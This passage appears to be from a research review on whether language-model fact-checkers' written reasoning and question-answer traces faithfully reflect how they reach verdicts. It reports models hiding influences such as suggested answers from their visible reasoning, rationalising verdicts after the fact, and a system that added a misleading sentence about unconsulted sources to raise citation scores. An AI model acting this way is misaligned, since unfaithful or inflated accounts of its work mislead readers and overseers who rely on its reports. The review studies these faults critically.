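Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied all three tests to chain of thought and to both kinds of question-answer decomposition. They used one model, which had the same base model as Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 each from HotpotQA, StrategyQA, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. The HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions require several facts to answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
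|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change under bias (average of the next two rows) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |
| User suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Every worked example has the answer "A" | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful method on every test. It was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought but 2.1 points more accurate than direct answers from a prompt with worked examples.

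The results for decomposition within a single context are mixed. Inserted mistakes changed its answers three times as often as they did with chain of thought, but cutting the reasoning short had about the same effect on both methods, and bias hurt decomposition more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank it above chain of thought overall, but only after rescaling the scores and taking a simple average. Someone who cares mainly about hidden bias would rank it below chain of thought.

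The suggested answer accounts for nearly all of the difference under bias. When the model answered directly after worked examples, the suggestion lowered its score by 16.6 points, a smaller drop than with either method that reasoned in one context. Writing out the reasoning therefore made the model easier to sway, and none of the reasoning that the researchers read mentioned the suggestion.

Factored decomposition had the best score for inserted mistakes, but that score is still far from perfect. The researchers judged that more than two thirds of the altered traces contained an error that should almost certainly change the answer. A model that always relied on its trace would therefore have changed its answer at least two thirds of the time, about twice as often as factored decomposition did.

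The format may explain part of the gap between 9.6 and 28.7 percent. One of the study's questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The decomposed trace has only two answers, 1996 and 2004, so changing the first to 2006 should reverse the conclusion. A chain of thought usually also contains introductory and repeated sentences, where an error matters less, and the model may correct a mistake as it continues. The test may therefore have partly measured how much information each step carries. Less padding is still useful to someone checking the trace, but the suggested-answer test shows that the model didn't disclose everything that influenced it.

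### Why separate contexts should help

A formula makes it easier to see where a bias can enter. Let $c$ be the claim together with any hint in the prompt, $q$ the list of questions, $a_i$ the answer to question $q_i$, and $v$ the verdict. To keep it simple, suppose that the model writes all the questions first, that no question depends on another's answer, and that the evidence is the same throughout. In one context, the probability of a particular trace and verdict is

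$$P(q\mid c)\;\prod_i P(a_i\mid c,q,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})\;P(v\mid c,q,a),$$

and with factored decomposition it is

$$P(q\mid c)\;\prod_i P(a_i\mid q_i)\;P(v\mid c,q,a).$$

Using separate contexts changes only the answering step. There, $c$ no longer affects the answers directly, and an early answer can't pull later ones in the same direction. The model still sees $c$ when it chooses its questions and when it decides on a verdict.

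A model biased toward accepting the Pelosi post could generate questions about whether she disclosed the trade and whether Biden supports electric cars. Both answers could be correct and grounded, and the verdict could follow from them, even though the questions avoided everything that makes the post misleading. The hint also appears again in the final step, where the model can discount answers that don't fit it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but expected its effect to be limited. Factored decomposition still lost 9.2 points to a suggested answer, and that loss must have come through the choice of questions or the final step, because the hint could reach the middle step only through a question.

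ProgramFC closes the second route by using a program to combine the answers with ordinary logic. The answers therefore determine the verdict by construction, and nobody has to test whether the last step used them. But the language model still writes the program with the claim in its input, and how it arrives at each answer remains hidden.

Fact-checking has a further problem because every claim suggests an answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that language models often shift their factual judgments towards an answer asserted in the prompt, whether the prompt attributes it to the user or to another source. They shift more when the prompt describes the source as more reliable. The Pelosi question about the date repeats nearly the whole assertion in the new context, while asking who bought the stock and when leaves most of it out. Separate contexts should therefore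 help more with open questions than with yes-no questions, although nobody seems to have tested this.

A method can reduce bias without being more faithful. In another experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, users described their own beliefs before asking a related question. An unbiased model would have disagreed with them about half the time. With factored decomposition, the model disagreed in 14.7 percent of cases, compared with 4.7 percent for chain of thought. But the chains of thought discussed the user's views, so they didn't hide the influence. Factored decomposition probably did better only because its questions left those views out.

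### When the model already has an opinion

More recent studies have looked at how a model's prior belief affects its reasoning. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They treated the probability each model assigned to each answer without any reasoning as its prior belief. They then examined separately how this belief affected the reasoning and how the model used that reasoning to answer.

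Most of the detailed analysis covers the model Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model had a strong prior belief, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other choices, and more often supported its original answer. When it was confidently wrong, most errors arose while it wrote the reasoning. Its answer usually followed from that reasoning, so a reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed would have found little wrong.

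Unlike a trace that the model ignores, a slanted trace can cause the final answer. It can therefore pass tests that cut the trace short or insert mistakes, even if the answer the model already favored shaped what the trace says. In fact-checking, the equivalent would be a model that has learned to treat a claim as false and so interprets each passage as evidence against it.

Models may rely less on prior belief when they are given the relevant facts than when they answer from memory. On StrategyQA, Wan and colleagues found that chain of thought raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.5 points without the facts needed for each question and by 7.4 points with them. The gain for a Llama model also grew, from 2.6 to 5.7 points, but the gain for OLMo shrank from 3.5 to 2.6. Good evidence might therefore reduce a fact-checker's reliance on prior belief, but the results are too inconsistent to count on it.

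A model can also have an answer before it writes anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) could predict models' final answers before the chain of thought began, using simple probes on their internal activations. Pushing the activations towards a different answer made the models change theirs. The models then sometimes invented facts to fit the new answer, and sometimes gave a conclusion that didn't follow from their reasoning. These results concern free-form reasoning, but a model that writes questions and answers in one context could do the same.

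### Does rewarding correct answers make reasoning matter?

Developers now train many models to reason by reinforcement learning, where the model writes its reasoning and an answer and is rewarded if the answer is correct. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that this training often doesn't make the reasoning more important to the answer, even though useful reasoning should lead to more rewards.

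They trained a small Qwen2.5 model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as geometry problems and matrix manipulations. Their main measure is a finer version of the test that cuts reasoning short. If the reasoning has $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ tokens and $p_T$ its probability after all of them. The causal importance of the reasoning is

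$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. A score of 0 means that the answer was as likely before the reasoning as after it.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18. A second score measured whether another model could reach the same answer from the reasoning alone, without seeing the question. That score fell on 17 tasks.

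Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended low, it did about as well as the model that reasoned. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was about 18 points more accurate. The simplest explanation is that training on outcomes makes reasoning matter only where the model needs it to get the answer right.

The study used small models and puzzles, so its figures don't apply directly to fact-checking, but the explanation probably does. A small model can often judge a claim directly about as well as it can with questions and answers, so training that rewards only the verdict does little to make the verdict depend on them. The problem seems fixable. On eight tasks with low scores, causal importance rose from about 0.05 to 0.4 when the model was shown 64 worked explanations before reinforcement learning. Rewarding causal importance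 directly also worked. Roy Dipta and colleagues have a similar aim in rewarding answers that change the verdict when deleted.

### Hints and hidden reasoning in newer models

Researchers have also repeated the hint test on models trained to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest acknowledgment rate for these changed answers, at 39.7 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest, at 89.9 percent. When the hint was an answer suggested by a user, the models acknowledged it less often than average, at 53.9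 percent.

Newer models can evidently do much better than the two from 2025, but the percentages depend on how the reasoning is judged. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on user suggestions the results of some methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

Another of Young's results may matter more for fact-checking. Reasoning models write hidden or separate "thinking" text before the answer that a user reads. By a keyword count, the models Young tested acknowledged hints in about 87.5 percent of cases in their thinking but only 28.6 percent in the answer text. When a fact-checker runs on such a model, its published questions and answers are normally part of the answer text. The 2025 AIC CTU system, for example, prompted a reasoning model for question-answer pairs and a verdict in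 one call. The model could have reached a verdict in its thinking before it wrote the first question, and the published pairs might leave out what decided the verdict. Separate contexts would help here too, because the model would have to think about each question without seeing the claim.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to relying on hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes cases that the hint test had labelled unfaithful, replaces the entire chain of thought with three dots, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the chain of thought contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. This is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", because a chain of thought can report some causes and omit others. But it is less reassuring for readers of a fact-check, who would want to know if the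 decisive cause was missing.

Tests of faithfulness may also be unreliable. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) includes a simple fact-checking task for evaluating them. It uses two models, one altered to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good test should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the change made to the model. This is useful because the researchers know the real reason for each answer, which they don't for an ordinary model.

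### Tests on fact-check verdicts

The nearest thing to a faithfulness test on fact-check verdicts is the one in which Deng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the sentences that a model had cited. Besides their fine-tuned models, they tested four models without special training. The table shows how much of each model's original accuracy remained, which ideally would be none:

| Model | FEVER, after one deletion | FEVER, after four | SciFact, after four |
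|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 33% | 5% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 56% | 32% | 7% |

After one sentence was deleted, others may still have supported the verdict. But even after four deletions, Llama kept almost a third of its accuracy on FEVER, though little on SciFact. It probably kept more on FEVER because its training had covered many of the Wikipedia facts behind the claims. When a model's training has covered a claim, the sentences it cites may therefore have had little to do with its verdict, even if they support it.

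Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, deleted written steps instead of evidence. They had language models judge claims as real or fake, with a step-by-step explanation that often ran to more than ten steps. For a claim $x$, an explanation $E$ and a verdict $\hat y$, the contribution of step $e_l$ is

$$\Delta_l=\log P(\hat y\mid x,E)-\log P(\hat y\mid x,E\setminus e_l).$$

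In explanations that reached the right verdict, 42.85 percent of the steps had a negative contribution, meaning that the verdict became more probable without them. Most contributions were close to zero.

These results don't directly show that the explanations were unfaithful. Large Qwen3 models wrote them, but the probabilities appear to come from a much smaller model, so Wang and colleagues measured whether a step helped another model reach the verdict. A step also scores lower when other steps repeat it, just as deleting one of the three "no" answers leaves the Pelosi claim refuted. Still, a long list of checks can mislead readers about how much work went into a verdict.

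Some systems are designed so that the judge, the component that gives the verdict, never sees the questions and answers. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a "question ledger" that writes up to three questions about a claim, searches for each, and records which ones the evidence answers. The judge reads only the claim and the selected passages, so the questions can affect the verdict only by changing which passages it gets. In small collections of relevant evidence, the judge received exactly the same input for 234 of 293 claims as it did after a single search with the claim. Publishing the ledger as the explanation for those verdicts would be misleading, even if every answer in it were correct.

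The written reasoning and the verdict can also contradict each other. One FEVER claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge found a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. An automatic check then found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". Someone who read only the reasoning would think the system had correctly refuted the claim.

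Pavlíček and colleagues also found a problem with running the three tests on a fact-checker. When they sent 293 identical requests to the same model a second time, 20 verdicts changed, even though they had set the model to avoid random variation. On such a system, inserting a mistake would seem to change about 7 percent of verdicts even if the model ignored the mistake. Chain of thought's 9.6 percent in the 2023 study would be barely above that level, while the 28.7 and 33.6 percent for decomposition would be far above it.

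A direct test of question-answer decomposition would therefore change one answer in the trace, rerun only the final step, and count how many more verdicts change than when that step is rerun with the trace unaltered. It should also compare a final step that sees the evidence with one that sees only the questions and answers. The second would probably look more faithful because it has to rely on the answers or on memory, but it has no way to catch a wrong answer.

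### Explanations written after the verdict

Some systems write their explanation after the verdict on purpose. InFact does this in its last stage, and a task in the CheckThat! 2026 competition made it explicit. Systems received a claim, the fact-checkers' verdict and a set of source documents, and had to write a full fact-checking article. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, describe the entry that came third of nine. It put the verdict in the prompt so that the model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, would write towards a known conclusion. They compared this with a plain prompt on 200 claims:

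| Prompt | Citation precision | Citation recall | Agreement with the fact-checkers' article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.051 | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| With the verdict to write towards | 0.210 | 0.304 | 0.311 |

Citation precision quadrupled and recall more than doubled, but agreement with the professional article, which the competition measured as entailment, barely changed. The two prompts may have differed in more than the verdict, so the verdict may not explain all of the improvement in citations. On the competition's test set, the system scored 0.295 for agreement, slightly below the 0.298 of a baseline that used GPT-5-mini and also received the verdict.

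Truong and Tian conclude that writing towards the verdict improves an article's citations much more than its reasoning. Better citations make an article look more trustworthy, so readers might believe it more even though its reasons are hardly closer to the fact-checkers'. The system also appended a sentence to its articles listing sources it had "consulted but could not" access. It had opened some of these and then filtered them out because they weren't similar enough to the claim. Truong and Tian say openly that the sentence was meant to raise the citation scores, but a reader would take it as a record of what the system had done.

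Being able to explain a verdict is not evidence of having reached it by that reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) planted labels in the input of language models judging summaries and found that the models' explanations often rationalised those labels. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people also gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched.

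An article written to support a journalist's verdict can still be a good explanation if it gives the journalist's reasons, and readers can check it against the sources. It becomes misleading when a system presents it as an account of how the system itself reached the verdict. A fact-checker that publishes questions and answers should therefore save the ones its final step received as input, because a set written afterwards could look just as good without having influenced the verdict.

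## What happens when an intermediate answer is plausible but unsupported?

If a system really derives its verdict from its intermediate answers, one unsupported answer can make the verdict wrong while the trace still reads well. Faithfulness doesn't prevent this. In tests by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, decomposed traces looked more faithful because they were more sensitive to planted mistakes. That sensitivity also makes a bad answer more likely to change the verdict. The defences tried so far catch only some bad answers, and many readers don't check for them.

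### An invented example

In an invented example, someone claims that the town of Eastmere spent twice its budget on a new library. A search finds a council report that lists the final cost as £6.2 million, and minutes from 2021 in which the council approves £3.1 million for "phase one".

| Question | Trace with one unsupported answer | Trace that keeps to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the library cost? | £6.2 million | £6.2 million |
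| What was its budget? | £3.1 million | Unknown, because the minutes cover only phase one |
| Was the cost twice the budget? | Yes | Unknown |
| Verdict | Supported | Not enough evidence |

Suppose also that the council later approved another £3.3 million for phase two, in a document the search missed. That makes the full budget £6.4 million. The library cost slightly less, so the claim is false.

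The budget answer is the only mistake in the first trace, since the arithmetic is right and the verdict follows from the answers. The £3.1 million figure appears in the minutes, so a check that looks for the number in the source would pass it. The exact two-to-one ratio makes the trace more convincing. Only someone who opens the minutes and notices the words "phase one" will find the error. The trace is also faithful, because changing the budget answer to "unknown" would change the verdict.

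### How such answers arise

Real models can infer more from a passage than it supports, as the model did in the Eastmere trace. *VeriTrail* describes a system that checks machine-written text against its sources. A review of the system's errors includes a statement from a book summary that Charlie is eager to reunite with her husband Harry. The evidence showed that she was eager to see him but never called him her husband. The checking model, a version of GPT-4o, accepted the statement because it inferred a marriage from the reunion. It also accepted a statement that NATO had supplied weapons to Ukraine, although the articles mentioned only NATO's member states.

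A model can also fill a gap from memory. The same checker accepted that the chipmaker NVIDIA works with other "tech giants" because it drew on the fact that Alphabet and Oracle are large technology companies, a fact the articles did not mention. The recalled fact was correct, but part of the difficulty is that a wrongly recalled answer would look the same.

Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, measured how much memory costs when it replaces evidence altogether. Their question-answer system, RAV, has three parts. One writes a question from the claim and the earlier questions and answers, without seeing the evidence. Another answers it from the evidence. They take turns until the question writer decides that it has covered the claim, or until they reach ten questions. A third part then reads the claim, questions and answers, and gives the label. The table shows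 macro-F1 with a Llama 3.1 model of 70 billion parameters in all three parts:

| Dataset | Answers from the evidence | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer, two articles | 0.768 | 0.647 |
| HoVer, three articles | 0.719 | 0.611 |
| HoVer, four articles | 0.679 | 0.590 |
| FEVEROUS | 0.906 | 0.629 |
| RAWFC | 0.592 | 0.495 |

HoVer and FEVEROUS have only two labels, so guessing would score about 0.5. On the hardest HoVer claims, answering from memory scored only slightly higher.

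A high score without evidence can also be misleading. The test set in *Beyond Verdicts* contains 84 false claims, each of which misrepresents a real scientific study. Without evidence, GPT-5 correctly labelled 85 percent of them false, Qwen3-32B 82 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 77 percent, so many of the correct verdicts did not depend on reading anything. All three did worse when given the full study, with Opus 4.7 falling to 45 percent. The models may have memorized the claims, which a fact-checking site had already reviewed, or they may tend to reject health claims that come without evidence.

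Another cause is trust in a weak source. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate. In some versions, one source backed its figure with impossible statistics. For example, it reported a 95 percent confidence interval just 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when a real one would be three to four points wide. They measured the source's influence as

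$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\hat y-c}{a-c},$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's estimate, $a$ the source's figure and $c$ the average of the others. A score of 0 means that the model ignored the source, and 1 means that it adopted the source's figure.

In one chat, the other sources put retention at about 82 percent and the doubtful source put it at 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still planned to answer 52 to 55 percent, an SPI of 0.82 to 0.91. When a source stood alone against the others, adding impossible statistics to a sensible description of its method raised its influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid statistics did. The models ignored sources whose method was obvious nonsense, but they mostly failed to check whether the numbers were possible given the method.

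Questions with a false premise can also lead to unsupported answers. If a system asks why Eastmere's library cost twice its budget, any direct answer implies that it did. RAV could generate such a question because its question writer may use facts only from the claim and earlier answers. Once an earlier answer gives the budget as £3.1 million, later questions can assume that figure. The answering model's instructions don't help much. They ask for fewer than ten words, which leaves little room to dispute a premise, and they mention that the evidence may contain the answer only indirectly, which encourages the model to read too much into it. They do allow the model to respond that it can't answer.

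### Which step fails?

Shukla and colleagues had three annotators look for the faulty step in RAV's mistakes:

| Source of the error | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | 14.29% | 15 |
| Answering it | 23.81% | 25 |
| Choosing the final label | 2.86% | 3 |
| Not enough evidence | 59.05% | 62 |

The last column is based on 105 claims because the percentages fit that number exactly, although the annotators received 180 misclassified claims from six datasets. The paper describes these 105 as the cases where all three annotators agreed on the label RAV gave. It's unclear whether they agreed with RAV or only with each other. If they agreed with RAV, some of these "errors" may be due to wrong labels in the datasets.

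The annotators traced 43 errors to a specific step, 25 to answering the questions and 3 to assigning the final label. Shukla and colleagues conclude that RAV's final step works well when the questions and answers are good. In ClaimCheck, by contrast, replacing only the model that gave the verdict more than doubled accuracy. But RAV's final step had less text to process than ClaimCheck's and never had to determine whether the evidence was sufficient.

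The 59 percent is surprising because RAV didn't have to search for evidence. The researchers supplied what should have been enough. For one dataset, they made this evidence by deleting the fact-checkers' commentary from nearly 3,000 PolitiFact articles so that the text wouldn't reveal the verdict. They dropped 18 claims that could no longer be settled, but others like them probably remained. None of the datasets has a label for insufficient evidence, so RAV had to choose a verdict even if it correctly answered "can't answer" to every question. We therefore can't tell from these 62 cases how often it made up an answer.

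For RAWFC and another dataset, the supplied evidence was the fact-checkers' own explanations. The reported 25 percent improvement over HiSS on RAWFC therefore doesn't come from a fair comparison, because HiSS had to search the web.

The second error analysis covers sub-claim decomposition. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, describe a system that splits a claim into statements, judges each one as true, false or unverifiable, and combines the labels with the all-parts rule, so one false statement is enough to make the whole claim false. They sorted the system's disagreements with the dataset labels into two groups:

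| Dataset | Claims | Dataset evidence outdated or incomplete | Model misread the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 500 | 57 | 53 |
| CoverBench | 733 | 73 | 125 |
| FACTors | 5,000 | 245 | 405 |

By this count, misreading caused wrong verdicts on 8 to 17 percent of the claims, but the true share may be higher. Eldifrawi and colleagues treated the dataset as at fault when three models, working from newly searched evidence, all agreed on a label that contradicted the dataset's. In a sample of 100 such cases, three annotators largely agreed that the new evidence was better.

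One of their own examples suggests otherwise. The claim was that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks were not effective in keeping the public from catching the coronavirus. According to the new evidence, the Surgeon General had discouraged the public from wearing masks early in 2020, and officials later reversed this advice and said it had been meant to save supplies. All three models labelled the claim false. But the claim concerns what the Surgeon General said earlier, and a later change of advice doesn't contradict it, so the dataset's label, true, looks right. The three models seem to have made the same unsupported inference, yet the analysis counts the case as a dataset error. Removing all the cases counted this way raised the system's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 0.78 to 0.88.

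Plausible errors are harder to spot than obvious ones. When a search for a claim about child kidnappings in Mexico returned an article about Donald Trump's Covid-19 diagnosis, the system labelled every part of the claim unverifiable and explained that the evidence was unrelated. For a claim that the UK government would combine its weekly flu and Covid reports, however, the model added a statement that the information itself would be combined. The evidence showed that the reports had merged but the data had not, so the system labelled the added statement false, and therefore the whole claim. Eldifrawi and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect this kind of error automatically.

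### How often is the reasoning ungrounded?

The Eldifrawi and Shukla analyses start from wrong verdicts, so they miss unsupported answers that happened to lead to correct verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* examines only correct verdicts, using models that wrote free-form explanations with no prescribed questions. GPT-5 broke each explanation into reasoning paths, each running from the study's findings to a specific fallacy in the claim, such as generalising too quickly. The researchers compared these paths with those in expert reviews. If a path differed, they checked whether the study supported it and whether it was enough to justify the verdict.

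| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning paths | 158 | 84 | 127 |
| Matched an expert's path | 19.0% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Different but valid | 62.7% | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| Grounded, but irrelevant or insufficient | 12.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% |
| Not grounded in the study | 6.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |

Most of the reasoning paths that differed from the experts' were still sound, so a system shouldn't treat such a difference as an error. But 13 to 20 percent of the paths that led to correct verdicts were flawed.

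The figures for ungrounded paths depend heavily on one person's judgment. To check a path, GPT-5 wrote five questions about each part of it and answered them twice, once from the path and once from the study. One author then compared the answers. This first check flagged 18 percent of GPT-5's paths as ungrounded, 19 percent of Opus 4.7's and 40 percent of Qwen's. The same author then reviewed the flagged paths and cleared most of them, because the questions had often been too generic. Those decisions may well be correct, but the author knew which model had written each path, and nobody repeated the check independently.

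Even a low rate of unsupported answers adds up over a trace. If 5 percent of answers are unsupported and the errors are independent, about 40 percent of traces with ten answers contain at least one unsupported answer.

### Does a false statement lead to a wrong answer?

An unsupported intermediate answer makes a wrong final answer more likely, but perhaps not by as much as the raw figures suggest. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied free-form reasoning from memory rather than fact-checking. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,000 short factual questions from each of two datasets and sampled 100 reasoned answers to each question. They extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, leaving out any that stated the answer. The same model then checked each fact separately using web search. They discarded reasoning traces with no facts or with facts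 that the search couldn't settle.

| Dataset | Right answers when all recalled facts were correct | Right answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Difficulty explains part of the gap, since a hard question makes both the recalled facts and the final answer less reliable. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces within the same question. They kept questions with at least ten traces containing a false fact and ten without one, and dropped those that the model always or never got right. For each question, they plotted the success rate of the first group against that of the second. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

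If those lines pass close to zero, a false fact reduced the number of right answers by about 15 percent. The raw figures imply reductions of 36 and 55 percent, so difficulty probably accounts for most of the difference. Even 15 percent could be too high, because a success rate based on as few as ten traces is imprecise, and that imprecision alone makes a fitted line flatter.

The recalled facts do matter, though. When the researchers switched off the model's reasoning and gave it only the list of facts, it recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. In one case, listing the first nine kings of Nepal helped it recall the tenth. Facts like these only help the model recall an answer, whereas the budget in the Eastmere trace is a premise of the verdict. A false answer in a fact-check could therefore do more harm than a false fact did in this study.

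### Can a system catch its own unsupported answers?

One defence is to make the model answer only from a passage it cites. *VeriTrail* numbers every source sentence and has the model return the numbers of the sentences it relies on. The program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a quotation. The model can still misread a real sentence, as in the Eastmere trace, where the cited minutes do contain £3.1 million. The citation is useful mainly because a reader can use it to find the relevant passage.

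Short citations can also make a model reject true statements. In one case, the checker correctly picked out a line about a fall in Nike's clothing sales but left out a heading several lines earlier that identified the region as North America. It then rejected a supported statement because the line didn't name the region. A cited passage should therefore include its headings and surrounding text.

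Abstention deals more directly with gaps. "Unknown" is the right answer about Eastmere's budget, and under the all-parts rule it leads to the right verdict. But abstaining helps only if the rest of the system can use the abstention. RAV's final step had no suitable label for it, and InFact's final step doesn't receive the unanswered questions. The evidence that a missing label does less harm than a wrong one is also weak, as Akhter and colleagues' rumour experiments showed. And a model that has inferred too much from a passage won't abstain, because it doesn't detect the gap.

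Checking each answer separately, in a fresh context, looks more promising. Pradhan and Goley found that models named the exact flaw in 95 to 100 percent of cases when they reviewed the source with the impossibly narrow interval by itself. In the group chat, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the interval in only 12 to 29 percent of cases, and even when they did, they endorsed the source about half the time or more. A system that reads all its answers together before giving a verdict may also overlook problems that it would have caught by checking each answer separately.

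Separate checks also raise false alarms. Every model criticised every valid source it reviewed, so a system that rejected any criticised answer would reject all the valid ones too. The checks also missed harder flaws. No model spotted an impossible p-value in the marketing scenario more than 23 percent of the time.

Telling the models what to check while they read all the sources together had mixed results. One prompt listed the exact statistical tests to apply, which a real user couldn't know in advance. It cut Opus 4.5's SPI by 0.39 for impossible statistics but also by 0.18 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley describe the effect as blanket scepticism, which seems too harsh for some models, since GPT-5.4's SPI fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones. But for Qwen and OLMo, the same prompt increased trust in both kinds of statistic.

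The recall experiments roughly indicate how much a good check could help. Gekhman and colleagues calculated that keeping only traces whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent on one dataset and from 56.9 to 59.8 percent on the other. More than half of each gain came from choosing traces that recalled any facts at all. In a real system, the checker should be a different model from the one that wrote the answers, though the Surgeon General example shows that several models can make the same mistake.

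### Tracing an error to its step

*VeriTrail* goes further and looks for the step that introduced an error. It treats a process as a network of texts that leads from the sources, through intermediate outputs, to the final output, and it works backwards:

1. Take a statement from the final output.
2. Find sentences that support or contradict it in the texts that the last step used as input, and judge whether the statement has full support.
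3. Move back to the inputs of those texts and repeat.
4. Stop on reaching the sources, or after a set number of rejections in a row.

If the system eventually rejects the statement, it finds the last round in which the statement still had support. The texts used as evidence in that round probably introduced the error. In the Eastmere example, the intermediate answers support the statement that the library cost twice its budget. One step further back, the minutes don't support the budget figure, so the error entered when the model answered the question about the budget.

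The method was tested on 734 statements from book summaries and 560 from answers based on a collection of 1,479 news articles. Neither set involves fact-checking verdicts. The comparison method, retrieval, finds the source passages most similar to a statement and judges the statement from those alone.

| Method | Unsupported statements caught, books / news | Rejections that were right, books / news | Balanced accuracy, books / news |
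|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after one rejection | 87% / 90% | 44% / 55% | 84.6 / 83.0 |
| Stop after three rejections | 71% / 56% | 76% / 85% | 83.6 / 76.3 |
| Retrieval | 70% / 58% | 40% / 66% | 76.5 / 74.0 |

Stopping at the first rejection catches nearly nine in ten unsupported statements, but about half of those rejections are wrong. Waiting for three rejections makes them more reliable but lets more unsupported statements through. An organisation that has people review every flagged answer might prefer to stop at the first rejection, while a fully automatic system might need to wait for three.

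The method attributed about two thirds of the errors in the book summaries, and nearly four fifths of those in the news answers, to a step before the final one. If fact-checking pipelines are similar, checking only the last step would miss where most errors begin. But these locations are the method's own estimates, and each version of the system correctly caught only 24 to 32 unsupported statements on average. The checker is also a language model, so it can read too much into a passage just as the original model did, as happened when it accepted Charlie's husband.

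### Do readers notice?

If automatic checks miss an unsupported answer, a reader might still catch it. The fullest test of how people use questions and answers is the 2020 study *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*. Crowdworkers judged 500 claims as true, false or in between and wrote at least 20 words to justify each verdict. They all had a search bar that blocked known fact-checking sites. Some had only the search bar, while others first read one of four kinds of brief:

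- a relevant passage from Wikipedia
- the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia page on each person or thing in the claim
- questions and answers written by a model
- questions and answers written by people

The researchers ran the study three times and counted a verdict as correct if it matched that of professional fact-checkers. A smaller group of graduate student volunteers judged 100 claims with the search bar alone or with either kind of question-answer brief.

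Question-answer briefs raised the crowdworkers' accuracy by 10 percent and the volunteers' by 4 percent. The crowdworkers' average time fell from 8.8 minutes to about 7, and the volunteers worked about 20 percent faster. In both groups, the human-written briefs helped most. The Wikipedia passages were no better than the search bar alone, and crowdworkers rated question-answer briefs helpful about twice as often as the passages. The volunteers spent roughly twice as long on each claim as the crowdworkers and were more accurate under every condition, which may explain their smaller gain in accuracy.

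About 45 percent of the crowdworkers who had the human-written brief never used the search bar, and they were less accurate than those who did. The briefs also made people more confident. Skipping the search may not have caused the lower accuracy, because careless workers may have been both less likely to search and more likely to be wrong. But their behavior does show that many people don't investigate further once they have a set of questions and answers.

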